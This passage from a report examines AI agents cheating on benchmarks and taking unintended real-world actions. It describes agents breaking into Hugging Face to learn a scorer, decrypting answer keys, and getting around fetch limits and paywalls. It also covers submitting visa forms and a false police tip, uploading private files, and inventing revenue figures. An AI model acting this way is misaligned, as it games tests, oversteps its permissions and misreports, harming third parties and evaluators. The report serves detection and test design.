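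The tasks themselves contributed substantially to this. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task, in which nobody could turn the specified flaw into a working attack. The benchmark's makers included such tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. Some of the 198 tasks may only be very difficult. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. The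 effects of an impossible task and a larger reasoning budget are hard to separate, because an agent that is stuck also tends to work for longer.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive differently. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI said the model had looked for secret information it could use to cheat. In August, METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answer keys. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, though they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR's account still fits the evidence better, because an agent that already has the correct flag has little use for an answer key. The motive may also have changed. OpenAI's timeline includes an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions on July 9, while METR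 dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to July 11.

### Cheating, permitted tools or a faulty task

Whether these agents cheated depends partly on the definition. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules and is used to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit, even without an intention to deceive. By this standard, every model that AISI checked in its hacking tests attempted to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. When AISI asked about these actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood what the task allowed.

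BrowseComp is harder to judge because Anthropic had not restricted how the model searched. The Decoder reports that the company therefore did not treat the behaviour as an alignment failure, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Outside a test, a user who wanted an obscure fact would probably be pleased if the agent found it in a published file. Pang and colleagues accept that opening benchmark files may be fine in everyday use. OpenAI acknowledges that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training.

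However, the model had already concluded that it was probably taking a test when it searched for the answers. It may have broken no written rule, but it could hardly have thought that the evaluators wanted it to copy them. Anthropic's wording supports both views. The system card calls the 11 cases "unintended solutions", but the program that found them is called a "cheating detection pipeline".

Another objection, made in *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, is that the answers had no real protection because the decryption key was stored with them. The post argues that saying the model "decrypted" the answers exaggerates what it did, and points out that login requirements, which are real access controls, did stop it. This is a fair criticism of the test's design and of any claim that the model showed great skill at code-breaking.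 It applies less to the rest of the case, because the model still had to work out from the wording of a question which test it was taking.

Scrambling a test's answers can keep them out of ordinary search results, even if the key to unscramble them is public. This protects against agents that would otherwise find the answers by accident, but it does little to stop an agent that is looking for them. That weakness doesn't settle whether unscrambling the answers is acceptable. The scrambling still shows that the test's makers did not want the answers read, and an agent has to notice it in order to undo it.

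The remaining explanation is that the evaluators specified the task badly. BrowseComp tasks require an answer but don't specify how to find it. Ludwig and colleagues found that a clear rule can make a large difference when they told coding agents not to look up the original repair. But models broke the rules in AISI's tests, and some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task, then continued anyway.

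Agents may have learned during training to search for the answer key or the grading code. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Rewards like this teach a model that its method does not matter as long as it gets the result.

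On ExploitGym, the tasks were faulty and the agents also cheated. An impossible task helps explain why an agent looks for another way to pass, but it does not give the agent permission to enter another company's computers. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

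Evaluators can correct a score without deciding whether the agent was at fault. Anthropic removed the improper gains from its BrowseComp results even though it did not consider the model's behaviour an alignment failure. An answer taken from the key is not evidence of how well an agent can search the web, even if no one told the agent not to use the key.

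## Detecting leaked answers and designing tests that resist them

Evaluators can correct a score only for the copied answers they find, and the evidence of copying is in the transcripts. Reading every transcript in full takes too long, so evaluators run quick automatic checks first and manually review only the runs that those checks flag. They can also design tests so that fewer answers leak, although every measure in use fails against some kind of leak.

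### From a full log to a confirmed case

The first step is to record every search query, every address the agent opens and the text it receives. An address alone does not show what the agent read, and the page may have changed by the time anyone checks. Commercial research agents often return much less. Wang and colleagues received only the answer, a summary and a list of visited pages from the ones they tested, so they had to compare each question with the content of those pages and confirm the matches by hand. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the record should include the full instructions, since a reviewer who doesn't know the rules can't tell whether the agent broke them.

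Next, a program compares the log with the test. Matching web addresses is the simplest method, but it flags far too many questions. On MedXpertQA, one of the medical tests that Wang and colleagues used, the agent's search results included a suspicious address for 994 of 2,450 questions, but the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 23 of them. Matching the text of a page against the text of a question is more precise, but it can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

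A leak detector can miss an answer that the agent pieces together from several pages. Luo and Peng tested a detector that looks for the question and the answer in the same source. For each source, it multiplies the share of the question's words that appear there by the share of the answer's words that appear there. The run's score is the highest product, from 0 to 1. When Luo and Peng split the planted answer between two sources, a run that used the leak outscored a run that succeeded without it only 38% of the time for one model and 14% for another, while guessing would give 50%. They had kept only split sources that scored 0.25 or less, so the experiment shows that the detector can miss split answers, but not how many natural leaks it would miss this way.

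In the third step, a language model reads the transcript for signs of copying. A keyword search is a poor substitute. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", meant to measure how often agents had refused to attempt hacking tasks. The search found a few refusals but missed others, because different models refuse in different words. Copying is hard to find by keyword for a similar reason, since an agent may say that it has found the dataset or may submit the answer without comment.

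### How CAISI's review tool works

CAISI built a tool of this kind because spot checks can easily miss behaviour as rare as successful copying. The first versions deliberately flagged too much, since people can discard false alarms but never see the cases the tool misses. One early rule flagged every internet search, and another flagged every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Neither rule is enough alone. In the library-bug example, a patch copied from the maintainers matches the expected solution exactly, so only the rule about internet searches would catch it.

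People then read the flagged runs and tightened the written criteria. The reviewing models gave the number of the suspicious message so a person could go straight to it. CAISI kept the human judgements to check later versions of the tool. Some of the early errors came from missing context. The reviewing models had trouble working out whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the result. They also raised false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks, where organisers hide flags in many different ways, and became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the official solutions. Concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore also helped.

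CAISI has several models review each transcript independently. During development, their disagreements showed where the criteria were unclear. In the finished tool, combining their verdicts gives a graded level of confidence and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

In the last step, people review the transcripts that the tool flags. This removes false alarms from the count but does not find missed cases, because nobody reads the other transcripts. CAISI therefore describes its figures as detections by the current version of the tool and warns against treating them as absolute claims about any model. The figures are also counts, not rates, and the number of attempts varied. Three detections for GPT-5 on Cybench and one for o3 therefore do not mean that GPT-5 was three times as likely to copy.

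A count also depends on whether it includes failed attempts. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models it checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task description, and none succeeded. Some cases fall between a failed attempt and a success. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Opus 4 looked at later changes in a library's history, but CAISI found no case in which the model had seen the fix it was supposed to write. Readers need the number of successes to correct a score, but they can learn more about the model's behavior from its attempts.

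### Estimating what the review missed

Evaluators have to read some transcripts that a detector did not flag to estimate how many cases it misses. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends comparing the detector's labels with human labels on transcripts that were not used to develop it. Wang and colleagues did a full human comparison only on Medbullets. Their detector caught 83.3% of explicit leaks there, probably 10 of 12, which is compatible with a true rate from about half to nearly all. On MedQA, people checked only the runs that the detector had flagged, so the miss rate there is unknown.

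Reading a small random sample of transcripts can't rule out copying. If someone reads 100 unflagged transcripts and finds no copying, the true rate among unflagged runs could still be about 3%, as large as the leak that Han and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Choosing transcripts strategically can help. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut, and runs by models that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. Looking for short runs would have missed the BrowseComp case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the answer key after hundreds of searches, so very long successful runs are worth reading too.

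Old scores change as detectors improve. Anthropic used a better detector to revise Opus 4.6's single-agent BrowseComp score, but it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration.

Published transcripts let outsiders look for problems the evaluators missed. Submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard include logs, so when users discovered that agents could read later fixes in the repository history, they could check how this had affected earlier results.

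### Running the test again with sites blocked

A transcript can show that an agent saw an answer, but not whether the agent needed it. To find out, evaluators can rerun the same tasks with the suspect sites blocked and measure how far accuracy falls on the flagged questions and on the rest.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the flagged questions and from 50% to 45% on the unflagged ones. The detected leaks cannot explain the second fall, which may come from the loss of useful pages, undetected leaks, or chance. If the loss of useful pages explains it and affected both groups equally, the leaks had raised accuracy on the flagged questions by about 15 points instead of 20.

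Testing an agent on the same questions with and without access to the site hosting leaked answers is a better way to measure their effect than comparing questions for which it retrieved a leak with the rest. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the questions from the science test GPQA for which agents had retrieved a copied dataset, the accuracy of Sonar Deep Research fell. Yet before the block, agents had done no better on these questions than on the others. The questions with retrieved copies may have been harder, which would have hidden the benefit in that comparison.

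Blocking a site can still overstate how much a leak raised a model's score, because it also removes legitimate sources. GitHub, for example, hosts documentation as well as fixes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) suggests that losing useful sources can lower scores sharply. It gave six models BrowseComp questions and a search tool for a stored collection of documents, with everything that supported the right answer removed. On average, the models found the answer to 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. Searching among irrelevant and misleading documents evidently drew them away from answers they could have given from memory. Ordinary site blocking removes much less, but a model's score with a site blocked may differ from what it would have scored if the leak had never existed.

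Copies on other sites cause the opposite error. If an agent loses access to the Hugging Face copy of a question but finds another on a forum, its accuracy hardly changes and the leak looks harmless. Because the two errors run in opposite directions, the measured fall in accuracy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the leak helped. Planting a leak, as Luo and Peng did, avoids both errors but provides no information about the leaks that agents find on the live web.

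### Blocklists and rescoring

Evaluators also use blocking as a routine precaution. A blocklist permits all outgoing traffic except to named destinations. Anthropic combined a blocklist with transcript review when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises part of the model's April 2026 system card. Anthropic blocked the search and page-fetching tools from reaching sources known to discuss HLE. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had retrieved answers from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without.

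Blocking both tools matters because an agent that can't find a page through search may still know or guess its address. A program the agent runs could also get around both blocks if it had its own internet connection. Using one Claude model to review another is also risky because related models may overlook the same things. CAISI partly protects against this by using several reviewing models.

Anthropic lists its HLE blocklist in an appendix to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Publishing the list lets other evaluators reproduce the conditions and notice omissions. However, anyone who reads it, including an agent, can also learn where to find material about the test.

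A blocklist stops only the leaks that somebody has already found, so it misses new copies and any unnoticed forum post or private blog that quotes a single question. Han and colleagues conclude that filtering addresses is not enough, and recommend several imperfect layers, including filters on what the agent can retrieve and audits of what it did retrieve. They also asked for several of the HLE copies they had found on Hugging Face to be removed or gated. This protects later tests but may make their own results harder to reproduce.

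After a review, evaluators can mark the flagged runs wrong or rerun them with the leaks blocked. Anthropic marked Mythos Preview's confirmed cases wrong, which takes little effort and removes any reward for copying but assumes that the model would have failed every one of those questions. Rerunning the questions, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp score, avoids that assumption. The rerun lowered that score by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 flagged questions wrong would have lowered it by 0.87.

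Anthropic's rerun was biased because it repeated only questions that the system had answered correctly, so the score could fall but not rise. A system that answers 87% of questions correctly would typically get one or two of 11 ordinary questions wrong by chance. Three of the 11 answers were wrong on the rerun, so some of those errors may have had nothing to do with the leak.

### Canary strings and encrypted answers

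A canary string is distinctive text that a test's makers put in its files so that AI developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data. It works only if everyone who copies the test also copies the string. Han and colleagues found that many copies on Hugging Face lacked the string, and that some people had removed it from HLE and GPQA before uploading them.

Even an intact canary string does little to prevent search-time contamination, because it does not stop an agent from reading the page. It would help only if the search tool withheld pages containing known canary strings. A forum post that quotes one question would still get through, since the person quoting it has no reason to include the string.

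Encrypting the answers with a published key, as BrowseComp does, mainly keeps agents from finding them by accident, and that protection ends when somebody posts a decrypted copy. Withholding the key would be more effective, but other researchers would then have to ask for it to run the test.

The same difficulty arises with official solutions, which CAISI's reviewing models needed to judge transcripts. CAISI therefore suggests that benchmark makers supply these solutions in a consistent format, but perhaps only on request or with protection against automated downloading.

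### Private test sets

Keeping the questions private is the strongest protection against direct copying of a test, because nobody can upload a copy of questions that were never published. But when a company runs the model on its own servers, testing it means sending the company the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed the private questions. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions.

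An agent with web access can also leak test questions, because it may type parts of them into search engines and other websites. Repeated testing can therefore gradually expose a private question set.

Keeping a question private doesn't hide an answer that exists independently of the test. Even if an evaluator picks a library bug that no benchmark has used and tells nobody, the maintainers' fix is still public. Keeping a test private also doesn't fix a weak grader. CAISI uses an unpublished version of CVE-Bench, with both public and private tasks, in which agents must exploit a specified software flaw to affect a server, such as by making it unresponsive. GPT-4o passed one task without using the specified flaw, by continuously sending the server random data until it stopped responding.

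Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check for faulty questions or inconsistent conditions. CAISI proposes sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so that others can examine the method while the remaining tasks stay private.

### Rules against looking up the test

Evaluators can tell the agent not to look for the answers. CAISI found that its instructions for Cybench did not forbid searching for flags or walkthroughs. Its instructions for CVE-Bench were too strict, because they barred the agent from using anything beyond the materials provided, although a human researcher would normally download the target's source code and study it. The new rules allow the agent to download and inspect the code but not to look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. They also count it as a failure if the agent produces the required effect by another route.

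Clear rules prevent misunderstandings, and they can change behaviour a great deal, as Ludwig and colleagues found with coding agents. They also improve detection. CAISI's review tool raised fewer false alarms after the rules were rewritten, presumably because they drew a clearer line between permitted and forbidden research.

However, some agents ignore such rules, which gives them an advantage over agents that obey if nobody enforces the rules. CAISI therefore recommends stating only rules that evaluators intend to enforce. People can find and discard the runs that break the rules afterwards if there are few of them. If violations are common, an automatic judge can mark them as failures during scoring, although its mistakes then affect the score directly.

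### Questions about very recent facts

A model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to a question about something that happened last month, and people have had little time to post the answer online. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a test based on this principle, with 335 questions that depend on facts published within the 90 days before the test was built.

The researchers began with databases of news events, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. They discarded widely reported events, which models may absorb quickly through later training, and facts that might soon change, such as box-office totals. Annotators then wrote questions that require several steps of research, with at least one clue from the 90-day period. The answer itself can be older. One question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and leads to one from 2020 in a different program.

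Other people checked that each answer was correct and unique. They also searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected a question if they found an older substitute for every recent page. Three more annotators then tried to solve each question, and the researchers excluded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The researchers report that scores with search were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but their results for the 11 models show gaps from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6. The table below covers the six models for which they also report answers from memory on the stored-document version of BrowseComp.

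| Model | BrowseComp questions answered from memory | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 points |
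| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 points |

The memory column counts a question if the model answered it correctly in at least one of four attempts, while the search columns give the average over four attempts.

The gap of nearly 30 points may have several causes. BrowseComp has been public since 2025, so agents may find leaked answers online or models may remember them, and the new questions may also be harder for agents. *LiveBrowseComp* does not measure the effect of leakage separately. When Pang and colleagues tested five other agents, blocking leaks lowered BrowseComp scores by between 0.1 and 5.1 points, which suggests that leakage explains only a small part of the gap.

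The researchers attribute the gap mainly to memory. They found that more than half of the agents' search queries on BrowseComp came from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved. This is consistent with an agent that guesses first and then searches for confirmation. But the table gives only weak support for memory as the main cause. MiniMax M2.5 could answer more than twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as Kimi-K2.5, yet its gap was only 2.3 points larger. Memory may have helped in ways that the first column does not measure, because a model that cannot name the answer may still have learned enough to narrow the search.

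To rule out a difference in difficulty, the researchers had people attempt both tests using only web search. Participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the tests are equally hard for people, but their difficulty might still differ for an agent, for example if its search tool misses many recent and obscure pages or its page reader handles a sports database badly.

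The rankings changed as well. Among the seven open models, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last on BrowseComp to second on LiveBrowseComp, and GLM 5.1 fell from first to third. Across all 11 models, however, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart was 0.87, and with so few models the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. This evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance on live search.

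Using recent facts protects a test only temporarily. LiveBrowseComp appeared in May 2026, and its questions are available on Hugging Face. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, so within four months there was a model whose training data could include the facts behind the questions, and perhaps the questions themselves. Evaluators can keep such a test fresh only by writing new questions, but then models tested at different times, such as spring and autumn, take different tests.

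## Messages, forms and purchases: unintended actions on ordinary websites

Discarding a run can correct a score but not undo the run's real-world effects. Agents have caused such effects while filling in forms, looking up public records and doing other routine office work on websites anyone can visit.

### How a test step becomes a real act

When an agent fills in a web form, the text usually stays in the sandbox's browser until the agent submits it. The website's server may then store the text in a database, email a member of staff, reserve a seat or charge a card. Evaluators normally clean up after a run by deleting the sandbox and starting a fresh one, but this does not remove the website's record. Deleting the sandbox can also make the action harder to undo, because the login or confirmation page needed to cancel it is lost unless the transcript has preserved it.

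Actions differ in how reversible they are and in who bears the consequences. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Action | Can the evaluators undo it? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | Normally nothing to undo | The site's owner, who pays for the traffic |
| Saving a draft or filling a shopping basket | Yes, if they still have the login | Almost nobody |
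| Opening an account or making a booking | Mostly, by closing or cancelling it | The site, and customers who find the slot taken |
| Placing an order | Sometimes, before the shop sends the goods | The evaluators, the shop and the courier |
| Sending a form to a public office | Only by asking the office to withdraw it | Staff, and people whose cases wait longer |
| Sending a message or posting in public | No, once somebody has read it | The readers, and anyone the message is about |
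| Uploading a private file to a public site | No, because a stranger may have copied it | The person whose information it contains |

An action that can be undone can still harm people who never agreed to take part in an evaluation. An agent that books the last table at a small restaurant and cancels an hour later has completely reversed its action, but the owner may have turned away a customer in the meantime. In one important respect, this is worse than wasting $50 of the evaluators' money on a useless purchase, which may be irreversible but harms only people who chose to run the test.

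Agents can burden a website just by reading it. A benchmark of 1,000 questions, with five runs per question and 50 pages per run, generates 250,000 page requests. Nobody would notice these if they were spread across the whole web, but if many of the questions lead to the same small archive, its owner pays for the traffic and other readers may find the site slow. Some public databases also limit each visitor to a fixed number of queries a day, and a test can use up the allowance of everyone who shares the evaluators' network address.

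### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four categories of such actions. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House but withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

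Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing old transcripts. According to a passage of the report quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the review began in July with security tests that Anthropic had meant to run offline. It later expanded to tests with internet access deliberately turned on. The reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins Anthropic had reported over the summer. They found no more, then searched for milder cases.

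Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, describes several of these cases. In one evaluation, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another, the evaluators told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

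Two other cases involved public data that government bodies sell. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 obtained data behind a local government's property map without paying. It did something similar with a state agency's database while a company researcher was using the model for ordinary work. In the most intrusive case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and ran commands on the university's server to finish its calculations.

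Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop and say that it can't finish the task. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, as the attacks by OpenAI's agents did. Persistence is a good explanation for the practice form, the paid data and the university server, but a poor one for Haiku's repeated submissions, because Haiku was apparently trying to stop and misjudged how the website worked. Training a model to give up sooner might keep it away from the real government form, but it would not teach the model to recognise which button completes a submission.

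The US State Department separately reported that Anthropic's agents had sent it 20 visa applications through its public website. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. These may be the submissions made after the practice copy failed, but Anthropic did not say which agency had received that form.

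Press reports disagree about when the applications arrived. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026, one in May and 19 in August. The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. The 19 applications to a government department went unnoticed for about 13 months by PJ Media's dates, or less than two months by HuffPost Greece's.

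### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the agent used the site's form to report that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, although the page had not described a suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message, which ends by asking the police to get in touch, though the agent left the name and contact fields blank.

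A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met with them the next day, according to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The company also ended the automated test and added a validation step to future tests. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

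Of the 81 days between the submission and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. The review of transcripts had begun in July, the month of the tip, but it started with security tests. A submitted form is also harder to spot than a break-in, because in a transcript it looks like part of the agent's task.

The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general. The agent sent the tip without logging in, creating an account or spending money. It left the name and contact fields blank, as one would expect from an agent avoiding personal data, but this made the accusation anonymous and nobody could follow it up. The only rule the agent might have broken was the ban on destructive submissions, and a model could easily take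 "destructive" to mean deleting or breaking something.

The evaluators had apparently thought of the usual ways a browser can cause harm and prohibited each of them, but the test still pushed the agent towards making a false statement. The obvious example task for a page that collects tips is to send one, and an agent that knows nothing about the murder would have to make one up. Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody had to consider whether a particular page was suitable for practice.

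Anthropic believes from the transcript that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though Search Engine Journal notes that the company may revise this view after further analysis. This is plausible given what the test asked for, but it does not entirely excuse the model, because a person with the same instructions would probably have seen that the form went to real detectives and picked another page. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls the case the first known instance of "a rogue AI" apparently trying to send a bogus tip to the authorities. "Rogue" suggests an agent that had stopped following its instructions, but this one roughly followed them and used poor judgement about where to do so.

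### How serious the cases were

Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, and it ranks them well below its earlier security incidents. The White House, in a statement about the same disclosure, referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". These descriptions are compatible because Anthropic was describing the consequences, while the White House was describing the acts themselves.

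The consequences were small partly because the police had a spam filter and the State Department did not process incomplete applications. These protections were not Anthropic's, and the evaluators could not have counted on them. A fairer measure of an action's severity would include its probable effect on a website with ordinary defences.

The false tip was unlikely to do much harm. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) quotes a police spokesman who said that people vet every tip before passing it on, and that investigators treat a tip as a lead to check against other evidence. Without the spam filter, the tip would probably have taken up some hours of a detective's time. The spokesman also said that these safeguards do not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knows something about a killing. His concern is reasonable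 even if only the practical harm is considered, because a process that visits random pages automatically can repeat the same mistake on many websites before anybody reads a transcript.

Nobody outside the companies can say how often these unintended actions happen. Anthropic published examples but not the number of runs in which they could have occurred. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. That total can't be converted into a rate for web tasks because it mixes successful acts with failed attempts, and ordinary use with tests, some of which were deliberate efforts to provoke misbehaviour. Harm can also go undetected, as with the false tip, which would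 not have appeared in anybody's count for 72 days.

### Uploads, sign-ups and emails

OpenAI has reported actions that left private material on other people's servers. *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarises them. One agent already had the data it needed but uploaded the file to a public service to try to get a source that its browser could cite. Another uploaded a photograph it had been given for its task so that it could use an outside image-search service. The users had not authorised either upload. Both uploads succeeded, but the steps they were meant to enable then failed.

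In a third case, several agents were building a spreadsheet together but could not open one another's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public service to share it. OpenAI said a faulty file set-up had encouraged this, and fixed it. An upload like this is easy to overlook because the agent is using it simply to move a file. Deleting the public copy afterwards does not help if a stranger has already downloaded it.

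Another OpenAI model, looking for revenue figures, tried to register for a data service with temporary email addresses. It never obtained the figures, and eventually made them up and attributed them to the website it had been asked to use. OpenAI discovered this ten days later. The company presents all of these as individual cases and warns against using them to judge how often such behavior occurs.

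Agents have also sent emails that nobody had approved. Upstox, the news service of an Indian brokerage, reports that Anthropic acknowledged Claude Opus 4.6 did this during internal pilot use while trying to complete its assigned tasks. These were pilots, not tests, but the mechanism is the same. The agent had a working email account, and sending a message seemed to be a step towards its goal.

Purchases are not among Anthropic's four categories. Evaluators can prevent them by withholding a means of payment. An agent needs only an internet connection to submit a form or send a message, so evaluators have nothing similar to withhold in those cases.

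### Longer lists of prohibitions

The simplest response to the Philadelphia case is to add form submission to the list of forbidden actions. That rule would probably have prevented the tip, but it is hard to word well. Search boxes and menus that sort flights by price are also forms, so an agent that took the rule literally could hardly use the web. A narrower rule against contacting people would allow the visa applications if the agent regarded them as paperwork, and neither rule mentions file uploads.

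Evaluators can instead list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. An agent allowed only to search, open pages and sort results has no permission to send a tip, even if nobody thought of tip lines when writing the rules. However, the agent will sometimes stop at a harmless step that the list left out, such as dismissing a cookie notice.

Both kinds of list work only if the agent follows them correctly. Haiku submitted the form despite a clear instruction to stop before the final submission. Detailed rules also change what the test measures. An agent that leaves a police website alone because its instructions mention police websites has shown that it can follow instructions, but not that it would recognise an unsuitable page by itself. An ordinary user who asks it to fill in a form will not supply a list of exceptions.

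### Stopping before the last click

In a stop-before-submit task, the agent does everything except send the form, and the evaluators then grade the completed fields. The test still covers most of the work, including finding the right page, understanding the questions and entering the details correctly.

Haiku's mistake shows that an agent cannot reliably tell which click is final, because websites do not mark it in any standard way. A button labelled "Continue" may open a review page on one site and submit the application on another, and the agent finds out which only by pressing it.

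Evaluators can place software between the browser and the internet to block the agent's final submission and record its contents for the grader. The agent then no longer needs to recognise the last click, but somebody must identify the corresponding request for every website in the test, and check it again whenever a site changes. This is feasible for 50 chosen websites but not for pages picked at random. Blocking every submission would not work either, because many long forms send each page separately and the agent would never get past the first. Letting the early pages through may leave a half-finished application with the agency. The 20 applications that reached the State Department were all incomplete.

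Even when it works, the design leaves out what happens after the click. Many websites check a form only after it is submitted, and then reject a date format or ask for a missing document. A test that ends at the click cannot measure whether the agent would notice the rejection and correct the form. The grader also has no outcome to check, because the website never receives the form.

### Dummy accounts and test payment cards

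With a dummy account, evaluators can let the agent change settings, save drafts and delete things without touching a real user's data. But messages from the account still interrupt real people, and orders still make work for warehouse staff. Many websites also forbid invented identities, so their owners may object to evaluators opening the account at all.

Test payment cards have a similar limit. Payment companies issue these card numbers so that developers can try out a shop's checkout. The numbers work only in test mode, and a live shop will decline them, so an agent on a live site can get no further than the declined payment. The evaluators learn whether it chose the right product and entered the right address, but not whether it would notice that it had ordered twice or could cancel an order.

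New accounts also lack the contacts, saved cards and subscriptions that make an agent's mistakes harmful. An agent can't pick the wrong contact from an empty address book, for example. Results from new accounts may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent would do in an account someone has used for ten years.

Evaluators can avoid involving any outsiders by building a copy of the website, as WebArena does with its shop. But a copy protects the real site only if the agent can't reach the real site when the copy breaks. In the government-form case, the evaluators provided a practice copy of the form but left the real one accessible.

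### Human approval

A person who had seen the murder tip before Haiku submitted it would almost certainly have stopped it. But for approval to work, the software has to request it, not the agent. If the agent decides when to ask, it will ask before the step it believes is final, and Haiku would have kept submitting forms because it expected the final submission to come on a later page.

Having a person approve every action that might change a website is safer but slow. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 runs, each with 20 such actions. At 15 seconds per decision, a reviewer would need about 83 hours, and would probably start approving actions without much thought after the first few hundred harmless ones.

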